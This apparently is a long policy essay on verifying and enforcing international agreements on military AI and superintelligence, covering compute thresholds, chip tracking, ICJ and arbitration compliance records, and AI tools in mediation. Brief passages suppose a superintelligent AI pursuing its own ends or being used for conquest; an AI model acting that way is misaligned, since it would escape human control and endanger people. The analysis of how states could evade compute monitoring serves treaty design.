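Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, would fail if it tried to inspect the most capable AI models. Those inspections could reveal other military secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or air defences.

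Suppose a treaty would save A 30 in spending on weapons, but inspections good enough to catch cheating would also show B how to defeat A's air defences. If this lowered A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, with 400 at stake, A's expected loss would be 40, which is more than the treaty would save. A would refuse the inspections even if it did not intend to cheat, and B might then take the refusal as evidence of a secret programme.

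AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. A warship normally needs cabins, kitchens and other crew space, but an uncrewed cargo ship with hidden missile launchers would not, so it could look like any other uncrewed cargo ship. A software change could turn a network of farm drones into a reconnaissance force.

### A cartel that makes military AI easier to recognise

Vaynman and Volpe would therefore try to make military AI look different from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. Their example is long-range rockets. In the early 1960s the superpowers kept missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Anyone with a satellite could then tell them apart, though neither government had made the change to help inspectors.

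For AI, the two political scientists propose a cartel, meaning a small group of leading states and companies that sets the rules and penalises outsiders. Members could put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a form auditors can read. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member would have to accept the same standards.

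Companies might have commercial reasons to join. Vaynman and Volpe note that the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year. Some timber companies accept inspections because certified wood sells for more, and governments could similarly reward AI companies with military contracts. But a Chinese company might not let an American auditor near its military work, and Beijing might not allow it.

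Watermarks help inspectors recognise declared military systems, but a cheat can leave off the watermark, and the undeclared system would still look civilian. According to the proposal, early standards make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. The comparison is weaker for software, which leaves no radioactive traces.

Vaynman and Volpe also say their plan would fail if a member could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, or if the rules exposed valuable company secrets. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, the temptation to cheat would be too great. The cartel might therefore work in a long contest among roughly equal powers, but not in the rivalry most likely to cause a preventive war.

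### A ban on superintelligence, backed by force

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement. It would stop all countries from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

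The main obligation is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. The upper limit is low, given that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. States would also have to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check.

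Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the coalition through an executive council that could add other members. They think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want the coalition to press every other country to join, offering security and access to AI to those that do and sanctioning those that refuse.

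Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones and move them into monitored buildings. They would check compliance with the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers. The draft also lets members respond to a violation with cyber sabotage, by seizing chips and, as a last resort, with military strikes on AI facilities. Members could take these measures even against countries that never signed.

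Such a treaty would have one advantage over the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, because an illegal training run is a clearer trigger than a vague bid for dominance. But the threat of force is believable mainly against weak countries. If the United States or China broke the rules, a strike on its data centres could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. The attackers would also struggle to claim self-defence under the UN Charter, because running a data centre in a country that has not signed the treaty is hard to describe as an armed attack.

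Governments also have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the sacrifice. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet. A government that sees a small chance of extinction and a large chance of enormous wealth may well refuse. A government that fears defeat by a rival's AI more than AI itself might still find a mutual halt attractive if it could check that the rival was complying.

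### Technology in exchange for restraint

A milder bargain could be modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American and Soviet security guarantees.

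Cullen O'Keefe adapted this idea to AI in a 2024 proposal called Chips for Peace. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that might otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting them, for example by restricting exports of AI chips. Regulators would have to check how members used their most powerful systems. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and cloud computing. This threat is believable because a few countries control most of the supply.

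Supplied AI technology is harder to restrict to civilian use than nuclear technology was. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3–5% of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. But the same AI chip can help a hospital find tumours or an army find targets. Suppliers could keep the chips at home and rent them out online, but customers would then have to trust suppliers not to cut off access in a crisis.

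This bargain also works mainly between states that lead in a technology and states that lag behind. The United States could offer AI to Kenya or Brazil in return for restraint, but China can build its own and has little reason to accept staying behind permanently. The NPT also does not stop a state that has decided to leave. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### A universal peace treaty

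In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a treaty in which all states would end their existing wars and promise not to start new ones, alongside a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. They argue that superintelligence would be especially dangerous in a world where governments still see war as normal, because a state might use it to conquer the others or the AI might fight for its own ends.

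Checking the central promise would be fairly easy, because everyone can see an invasion. Cyberattacks and support for rebels would be harder to prove, and inspectors for the AI convention would run into the dead zone. For enforcement, Carayannis and Draper rely heavily on "conforming instrumentalism", the idea that governments join and keep treaties out of both self-interest and pressure to behave like their peers. They hope the treaty might even influence a superintelligent AI with its own goals.

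The UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, as the Kellogg–Briand Pact did before it, so another promise would give governments little new reason to comply. It would also not stop a rival's AI from growing more powerful, and a government would still have to ask whether that rival would keep its promise once it was stronger. The proposal may be more useful for ending current wars, since a worldwide signing could let leaders stop fighting without appearing to surrender to one enemy.

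### What inspectors could check now

Large AI projects leave physical traces, which makes them easier to check than most software. Training a leading model takes thousands of the best chips, which come from a few factories. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the equipment either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

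| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Prospects now |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images and electricity use | Good |
| Who receives new AI chips | Factory and sales records | Good if the producing countries cooperate |
| Where older chips have gone | Registration, searches and intelligence | Mixed, because owners resell and smuggle them |
| What the chips in a known building are doing | Monitoring devices and records of the work | Limited until the equipment is ready |
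| Whether someone has found a better algorithm | Interviews and whistleblowers | Poor |
| Whether a drone can attack on its own | Its software and records of its attacks | Poor |

Inspectors can detect a giant data centre from its power use, but they might not detect a smaller one that violates a treaty. A thousand Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, need about 1.4 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment, roughly as much as a large hospital. Running at half their top speed, they would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. A higher limit would be much easier to police, but it would allow more dangerous models. Inspectors could find some of the violations that power use doesn't reveal through chip purchase records and tips from data centre staff.

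Inspectors can know where AI chips are without knowing who is using them. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI on chips there. An inspector who only counted chips in China would have missed the project.

Inspectors at a known data centre would want to tell whether its chips are training a model or running a finished one. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data, so a device that limits or records this traffic could help. But some modern training consists largely of having a model produce answers and rewarding the good ones, which looks much more like running a finished model. The inspected country would also want proof that the device wasn't copying its secrets.

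Better algorithms would weaken even a perfectly enforced limit on computation. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years of research would let a project with 10²⁴ FLOP match one that previously needed eight times as much. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but ideas for better algorithms are easy to hide. States would probably have to lower the limit regularly, and to renegotiate it under pressure.

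Drones are even harder to check. Software determines whether the same aircraft waits for a pilot's order or chooses its own target, and its owner can change that software after the inspectors leave. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that a treaty organisation hold digital fingerprints of attack records. These might help show that a person had ordered a particular strike, but they couldn't reassure a neighbour before a war that ten thousand piloted drones would remain piloted.

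A treaty could limit whole classes of machines, whether people or software control them, so that inspectors wouldn't have to check the software. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1987 to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads, so inspectors didn't have to work out which ones were nuclear. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Similar limits might work for robotic warships and large combat drones, which are expensive and fairly easy to count. They would be almost useless for the small drones that do much of the killing in Ukraine, because workshops there build them by the million.

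## Will powerful states accept the rulings of courts and arbitrators?

Powerful states usually obey a court or an arbitrator when they have agreed to let it hear the case and can tolerate losing. They have often rejected rulings that affect their security, and nobody has made them comply. An AI treaty would face the same problem. Inspectors can report what they saw in a data centre, but someone still has to decide whether it broke the treaty and what the offender must do about it.

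### How a dispute reaches The Hague

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's main court, and its 15 judges hear cases only between states. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), which dates from the 1899 Hague Conference, helps states set up arbitration tribunals, usually with three or five members.

Every UN member belongs to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but nobody can sue a state there without its consent. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) explains that a state can agree to submit a particular dispute, or accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance over disputes about a treaty. A state can also declare that it accepts jurisdiction over any legal dispute with another state that has done the same. *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026) counts 75 such declarations and more than 300 treaties that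 give the Court a role. According to the Court's handbook, if a state applies without any of these forms of consent, the case does not go on the Court's list unless the other state agrees.

When governments wrote the Court's statute in 1945, they considered making its jurisdiction compulsory for all states, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed this. Arbitration also requires a state's consent, though the state may have given it years earlier by joining a treaty.

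When consent comes from a treaty, the judges can rule only on that treaty. Ukraine sued Russia over its support for armed separatists under a convention against financing terrorism. The Court decided that the convention covered money but not weapons or training camps, so it threw out most of the case (TRT World's *ICJ rejects most of Ukraine's 'terror' case against Russia*). It did not decide whether supplying the weapons broke some other rule.

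### One permanent member accepts, and all five can veto

Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Britain's declaration but none from Russia or the United States. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. China rejected its previous government's declaration in 1972, and the Soviet Union never made one. Britain's declaration excludes some disputes, including those with present and former members of the Commonwealth. Other states can still sue all five permanent members under particular treaties.

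A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment under Article 94 of the UN Charter. The Council doesn't have to act, and Garay and colleagues note that it never has. A permanent member can veto enforcement against itself or an ally.

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority in 2017, its first such finding against any state (WPXI's *For the first time, UN's highest court finds a country responsible*). It ordered Myanmar to let refugees return, prosecute those responsible and pay compensation. Myanmar's president said his government would not carry out requirements it considered inappropriate, according to *Can the UN make Myanmar comply with the Rohingya genocide ruling?* (2026). The Security Council is expected to discuss the ruling on 7 December. Daniel Forti of the International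 Crisis Group thinks China and Russia would probably block any attempt to enforce it (Arab News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide*).

On the day of the judgment, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States declared in Shenzhen that state consent was "of paramount importance". They added that the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, and "other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The declaration does not name the ICJ, but three of the five governments with a veto have said publicly that they are wary of international courts.

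Garay and colleagues want to get around the Security Council veto. They argue that because the UN Charter bans force, every state has an interest in keeping courts effective, so obedience to an ICJ ruling is a duty owed to all states. Any state could then respond to defiance with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. This might put real pressure on Myanmar, but much less on China or the United States, since few governments can afford a trade war with either.

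### Why Britain paid and Argentina refused

During the American Civil War, an English shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the British government failed to stop it from sailing. The *Alabama* captured or sank about 65 merchant ships. After the war the United States demanded compensation, and some American politicians suggested that Britain hand over Canada. In 1871 the two countries agreed to arbitrate and wrote down the rules the tribunal would apply, including a neutral state's duty to use "due diligence" to prevent such ships from leaving its ports.

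The case almost collapsed when the United States also claimed the cost of prolonging the war, which could have been enormous. The arbitrators ruled out that claim before considering the rest. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million, and Britain paid. Britain could easily afford the sum, and because it had the most merchant ships, it had a lot to gain from a rule that would stop neutrals from arming its enemies.

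In 1971, Argentina and Chile also agreed to arbitrate their dispute over three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel. In 1977, five arbitrators, all ICJ judges, awarded all three islands to Chile. Argentina's military government feared that the islands would give Chile rights far into the Atlantic, and declared the award void. In December 1978, it ordered an invasion, then called it off at the last moment as Pope John Paul II offered to mediate.

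Under their 1984 treaty, Chile kept the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed sea. The Pope's envoys could trade islands for sea, whereas the arbitrators had to say who owned the islands and where the boundary ran. But the mediation took almost six years, during which Argentina lost the Falklands War and became a democracy. More than 80% of Argentine voters backed the settlement in a referendum.

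The United States never agreed to the case that Nicaragua brought in 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. It had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed, it tried to exclude disputes with Central American countries, but the Court held that this required six months' notice. The United States withdrew from the proceedings and later withdrew its acceptance of general jurisdiction. In 1986 the Court ordered it to stop its unlawful actions against Nicaragua and pay compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to the United States, dropped the claim.

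China had consented in advance too, by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sends many disputes to compulsory arbitration. The Philippines began arbitration against China under the convention in 2013, and China refused to take part. In 2016 the tribunal, for which the PCA provided the staff, found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China called the award void and kept its bases on the artificial islands it had built there.

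*Why Comply* (Jones 2012) links compliance to outside pressure, a real need for a final answer, a clear ruling and favourable politics at home. Clarity doesn't explain much here, because Argentina, the United States and China all understood what they had lost. What obedience would have required seems to matter more. Britain had to pay money, while the other three would have had to give up a military or territorial position that each was strong enough to keep. Agreeing to submit the particular case probably helps, but Argentina did that and still prepared for war.

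Venezuela may soon provide another test. In 1899 arbitrators fixed its border with what is now Guyana. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026) that Venezuela respected the result for six decades before rejecting it in 1962. Venezuela now claims about two thirds of Guyana. It attended the ICJ's hearings, which ended in May 2026. But on 20 November its acting president said it would not accept the Court's decision, whatever it is (The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026)).

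### How often do losers comply?

The most encouraging figures come from *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007), which covers every ruling on these issues by the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides eventually carried out 28 of the 29 rulings, three of them after further litigation. The exception was the ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam on the Danube. Both sides complied in all nine cases between two undemocratic states, so compliance isn't limited to democracies.

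Other counts are less flattering. Garay and colleagues bring together several of them.

| Rulings | Period | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial, river and maritime rulings (Mitchell and Hensel) | 1923–2007 | 28 of 29 |
| ICJ judgments (Colter Paulson) | 1946–1987 | 80% in full |
| ICJ judgments (Colter Paulson) | 1987–2004 | 60% in full |
| ICJ emergency orders (Matei Alexianu) | Two decades to 2023 | About 50% |

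Mitchell and Hensel's sample leaves out Nicaragua's case against the United States, which wasn't about territory, rivers or the sea. It also leaves out the South China Sea and Beagle Channel awards, because arbitrators made them. Some of the coding is debatable. They count Iceland as having complied with two 1974 judgments on fishing, but the legal scholar Constanze Schulte lists that dispute among four in which a state openly defied the Court. They also count Thailand as having complied with the 1962 judgment that gave Cambodia the temple of Preah Vihear. Thailand did withdraw from the temple, but the two countries have since fought over the land around it and clashed along their border again in 2025.

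The apparent decline in compliance may also be due to states bringing harder cases, even if governments respect the Court as much as ever. The Court handled one or two cases a year in the 1970s and now manages 20 to 30, including some about wars in progress. AP's *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) calls this the busiest period in its history.

The same reasoning undermines the high figures, because states mostly litigate disputes they can tolerate losing. If the prize in the running example is worth only 15, war is worth −1 to A (60% of 15, minus 10) and −4 to B, so whichever side loses in court does better by accepting the ruling. If the prize is worth the usual 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and the loser has good reason to fight. If governments take only the disputes worth 15 to court, the losers will accept almost every ruling, but that record will be very weak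 evidence of what would happen in disputes worth 100.

Some of the 29 cases involved serious disputes. Libya and Chad had fought a war over the Aouzou Strip before the Court awarded it to Chad in 1994, and Libya withdrew within months. Nigeria handed the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, a much weaker neighbour, after losing in 2002, but this required a further agreement in 2006, which the UN brokered and the United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed. So a court can settle a serious dispute, but outside powers may have to help arrange the losing state's withdrawal.

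Mitchell and Hensel find in *International institutions and compliance with agreements* that states are more likely to keep agreements when an international institution helps to settle the dispute, especially if its decision is binding. This is evidence that binding rulings have some value, but it can't fully separate the effect of the institution from the attitude of governments that were willing to bind themselves.

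### Why leaders choose a court

Leaders sometimes go to court because they have decided to make a concession and need to be able to blame the ruling for it. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, call this political cover. In almost 1,500 rounds of talks over territory between 1919 and 1995, they found that governments turned to a court or arbitrators only about 30 times (2%). Governments were more likely to do so when leaders faced strong domestic opposition and when the public cared strongly about the dispute. Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, similarly found that governments commit to arbitration when domestic politics stops them from making concessions themselves.

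Suppose A and B could agree to split disputed land worth 100, with 60 going to A and 40 to B, but B's leader would lose support worth 15 by signing the deal. The deal would then be worth 25 to the leader, who would prefer a war worth 30. If a court ordered the same split and the leader lost support worth only 5, accepting the ruling would be worth 35, so the leader would prefer it to war even though the military balance hadn't changed.

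This complicates the claim that states only litigate trivial matters, because the public may care deeply about land that its government has privately given up on. But it means that courts help mainly when leaders want a way out of the dispute. They help little when a leader wants the territory, as Argentina's did, or when one side fears what the other will be able to do in ten years.

### Who would pay for an AI attack?

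No international court has yet decided who is responsible for an attack by an autonomous weapon or an AI agent. Existing law would answer much of this question, but the victim would first need to show that the attacker has consented to the court's jurisdiction.

| Claim by B | What B would have to prove | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A's autonomous drone sank B's ship | The drone belonged to A's armed forces | Wreckage, radar tracks, radio signals and A's records |
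| A sabotaged B's data centre | A's officials did it or directed it, or failed in a duty to prevent it | Server logs, the malicious code, payments and intelligence |
| A trained a larger AI model than a treaty allows | The project passed the limit | Chip records, electricity use, inspectors' reports and witnesses |

If A's drone sinks B's supply ship by mistake, as in the earlier scenario, B wouldn't have to show that anyone told the drone to attack. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A could argue that it made an honest mistake, but lawyers disagree about how far that would excuse A.

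A close precedent dates from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the ICJ under aviation treaties. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. B might not reach a similar settlement, because aviation treaties don't protect supply ships, and the law of the sea convention lets members exclude military activities from arbitration.

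Proof can also be a problem. After a mine damaged an American frigate in 1988, the United States produced mines with matching serial numbers from an Iranian ship. The Court said in 2003 that this evidence was highly suggestive but not conclusive. B would have a weaker case if it were attacked with an unmarked drone that thirty countries can buy. But in its first case, the Court held Albania responsible for mines that killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946, though Britain could not prove who had laid them. The judges reasoned that Albania watched those waters so closely that it must have known about the mines. The Court might reason the same way about an attack that B could trace to a closely guarded military computer centre.

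It would be harder to hold a state responsible for sabotage by hackers. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that the United States had trained, armed and paid the Contras, but did not hold it responsible for their killings because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States controlled those operations. If A gave a criminal gang an AI hacking tool and the gang chose the data centre as its target, B might be able to hold A responsible only for supplying the tool.

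In the *Alabama* case, a private shipyard built the ship, and Britain was at fault for failing to stop it. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, China could similarly argue that the American government should have supervised the company better. China would need to show what officials knew and what they could reasonably have done. Nobody has settled what due diligence requires of a government whose companies build AI agents.

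B might also have to reveal secrets to win, because the best proof of who attacked could come from a spy or a hacked computer. The Court can ask A for records but can't seize them. In the Albanian case, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against Britain for doing so.

Autonomous weapons could make intent especially hard to prove. The judges in the Myanmar case found that the only reasonable inference from the army's conduct was an intent to destroy the Rohingya in the area (JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*). If drones had done the killing, the government might have offered a faulty target-recognition system as another explanation. Whoever brought the case would then want evidence that officials saw whom the drones were killing and kept sending the drones out.

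A breach of an AI treaty would be the most suitable claim for a court, provided that the treaty names a court to hear it. The treaty could also require members to preserve training records, and direct judges to assume that any destroyed records would have counted against the member that destroyed them. Slowness would still be a serious weakness. Gambia waited seven years for its judgment against Myanmar, and an illegal AI project would take far less time to finish. The Court can issue emergency orders much faster. Eighteen days after Ukraine applied, it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia ignored the order.

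### Could an AI be the arbitrator?

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past awards (HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025)). The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator signs the decision and remains responsible for it. The association expects cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 (Akin's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR*). It plans to extend the service to other industries and kinds of dispute (Hill Dickinson's *AI arbitrators*).

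No one seems to have seriously proposed letting an AI decide a dispute between two states. The closest scholars have come is discussing AI arbitrators for claims by foreign investors against governments. An AI couldn't join the ICJ without a change to the Court's statute, which all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have to ratify. Arbitration is more flexible. French and Dutch law require a human arbitrator (Library of Congress, 2021), but two governments could write their own rules for a dispute between them.

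Powerful states might have reasons to accept rulings from an AI. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that ICJ judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time. Before agreeing to use an AI, two governments could test it for this bias on hundreds of invented disputes, more than any human judge would agree to hear, and swap the countries' names to see whether its answers changed. An AI could also rule within weeks, which would be valuable after an incident that might otherwise lead to retaliation.

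But most of the leading AI systems come from the United States or China, and a government that distrusts a rival's judge will hardly trust a rival's software, which might contain a bias that tests don't reveal. The software would also have few cases to learn from, because the ICJ has heard fewer than 200 disputes between states in 80 years, ranging from fishing to genocide. Bell (2025), in a speech as Chief Justice of New South Wales, mentions a 2016 algorithm that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with up to 79% accuracy. That algorithm used the court's published judgments, including the judges' own account of the facts, which made its task easier than predicting a decision from the two sides' arguments. Today's models are far better at legal reasoning, but accurately predicting what judges would decide doesn't give the losing side a reason to comply.

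Companies have a reason to comply with awards, because national courts in more than 170 countries can seize the property of a firm that ignores one. Even for companies, Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Complying in the Shadow of the Award* that the often-quoted 90% rate of voluntary compliance has never been properly tested. Slow arbitration was not the reason Argentina and China rejected the awards against them. An AI arbitrator might also give a leader less political cover than a panel of eminent judges, since opponents could ask why the government had let a machine give away an island.

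AI looks more useful for calculating payments after governments agree who owes them. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission handled about 2.7 million claims against Iraq, using computers to match similar claims and statistical sampling to check them. It awarded $52.4 billion, which Iraq finished paying in 2022. If a cyberattack emptied a million bank accounts, AI could sort the claims similarly, while human commissioners reviewed a sample and heard appeals.

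## What has AI contributed to mediation and peace talks?

AI has helped mediators consult more people and compare possible terms faster, but nobody has shown that it has ended any war sooner. A mediator, unlike a court, can't impose a result. Mediators and researchers have tried AI at four points in the peace process.

| Use | What the AI does | Obstacle it might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Forecasts where violence is likely | Outsiders step in too late |
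| Consultation | Sorts the views of hundreds or thousands of people | Leaders misjudge what their public would accept |
| Drafting | Proposes terms and estimates how each side would react | Nobody has found a deal that both sides prefer to war |
| Ceasefire monitoring | Flags possible violations in images and other data | Each side fears that the other will cheat unnoticed |

### Warning that violence is likely

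Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run a forecasting system called ViEWS. It learns from past conflicts how deaths relate to conditions such as earlier violence, political exclusion and poverty. Every month it forecasts deaths from political violence up to three years ahead. It does not predict who would win a conflict.

*Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) compares the deaths that a forecasting system predicted in May and in June for September 2025. The forecast for Ukraine rose from 252 to 465, while the forecast for Syria stayed at 194. Both figures for Ukraine were far too low, since the two armies together were losing thousands of soldiers a month. Mathen and Sharma conclude that the system is better at predicting where people will die than how many.

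Mediators already know about ongoing wars such as Ukraine's, so a warning is most valuable for a country that is still at peace. Those forecasts are harder because the best predictor of violence is recent violence. Suppose that 3 of 150 peaceful countries will be at war within a year. A system that catches 90% of the coming wars and wrongly flags 10% of the other countries would give about 17 warnings, about 15 of them false. UNU's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* points out that a warning can stigmatise a country or help to justify an intervention, so false warnings can do harm.

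Even a correct warning only gives outsiders time to act, and the public warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine didn't prevent it.

An Israeli start-up, Project Didi, is trying to detect "moments of ripeness", when enemies may be ready to talk, according to TBIJ (2024), a British investigative news organisation. In the usual theory, such a moment comes when both sides are stuck in a painful stalemate and can see a way out. These moments will be hard to detect from public statements, because a leader who admits exhaustion invites harsher demands.

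### Asking thousands of people what they want

Since 2020, the UN has run more than 60 "digital dialogues" on an online platform called Remesh, in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti. A moderator asks an open question, participants type their answers, and each participant then votes on a sample of other people's answers. Software estimates how they would have voted on the rest from the pattern of votes cast. Within minutes the moderator can see which answers have wide support, and how that support differs between, say, men and women or north and south.

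In Libya, the UN's acting envoy, Stephanie Williams, held dialogues like this during the 2020 ceasefire negotiations, and about 1,000 people could join a single session. In Yemen, more than 500 people took part in a two-day consultation in June 2020 on a ceasefire and the future of the political talks. CMI, a Finnish mediation organisation, has used AI in similar consultations on Sudan since April 2023.

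Mathen and Sharma argue that the dialogues made the talks more inclusive and gave them legitimacy, but they report no measured effect on any agreement. The timing of later events doesn't show whether the dialogues helped either. Libya's warring sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, but by then Turkish forces had helped defeat an assault on the capital, which gave both sides a strong reason to stop. Libya's political talks then set elections for December 2021, but these never took place because rival leaders couldn't agree on the rules. In Yemen, a truce came almost two years after the consultation. In Sudan, fighting continued after CMI's work began.

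Consultations could still help when a leader overestimates how much a deal would hurt them politically. A court ruling can reduce that harm, as in the earlier example of B's leader, while a consultation could show the leader that the harm would be smaller than they thought. But a consultation works this way only if the leader cares what the public thinks.

The most ambitious consultation took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced joint statements between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues because they didn't trust each other enough to start together. All three groups then joined a final dialogue.

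The organisers ranked each answer partly by its support in the group that liked it least. An answer with 95% support among Israelis and 40% among Palestinians scored 40 on this measure, below one with 70% support in both groups. This stopped the larger side from outvoting the smaller one. A language model then combined the best answers into clear statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted. The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

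That is impressive agreement for people on opposite sides of a war, but all of them already worked for peace. The project had no comparison group, and Konya and colleagues call it a case study, not research. The project shows that the method can find common ground between people who are looking for it, but the Israeli government and Hamas took no part.

### The Habermas Machine

The best experiment on AI mediation took place far from any war. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their 5,734 participants were British residents, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

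1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new versions that take account of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

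In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism.

The discussions also brought people closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80–20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. People also seem to have moved closer together when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may be due more to the method than to the AI.

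Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, which were more entrenched, didn't change.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Some of the same researchers published a follow-up essay, Tessler, Evans and colleagues' *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). It warns that a system seeking approval from very large groups might produce bland statements, and that people who never meet may not build the trust needed to carry out an agreement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a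 very small test that is closer to mediation, comparing AI and human mediators who prepared 38 students for an imaginary quarrel between roommates.

### What changes when the parties are armed

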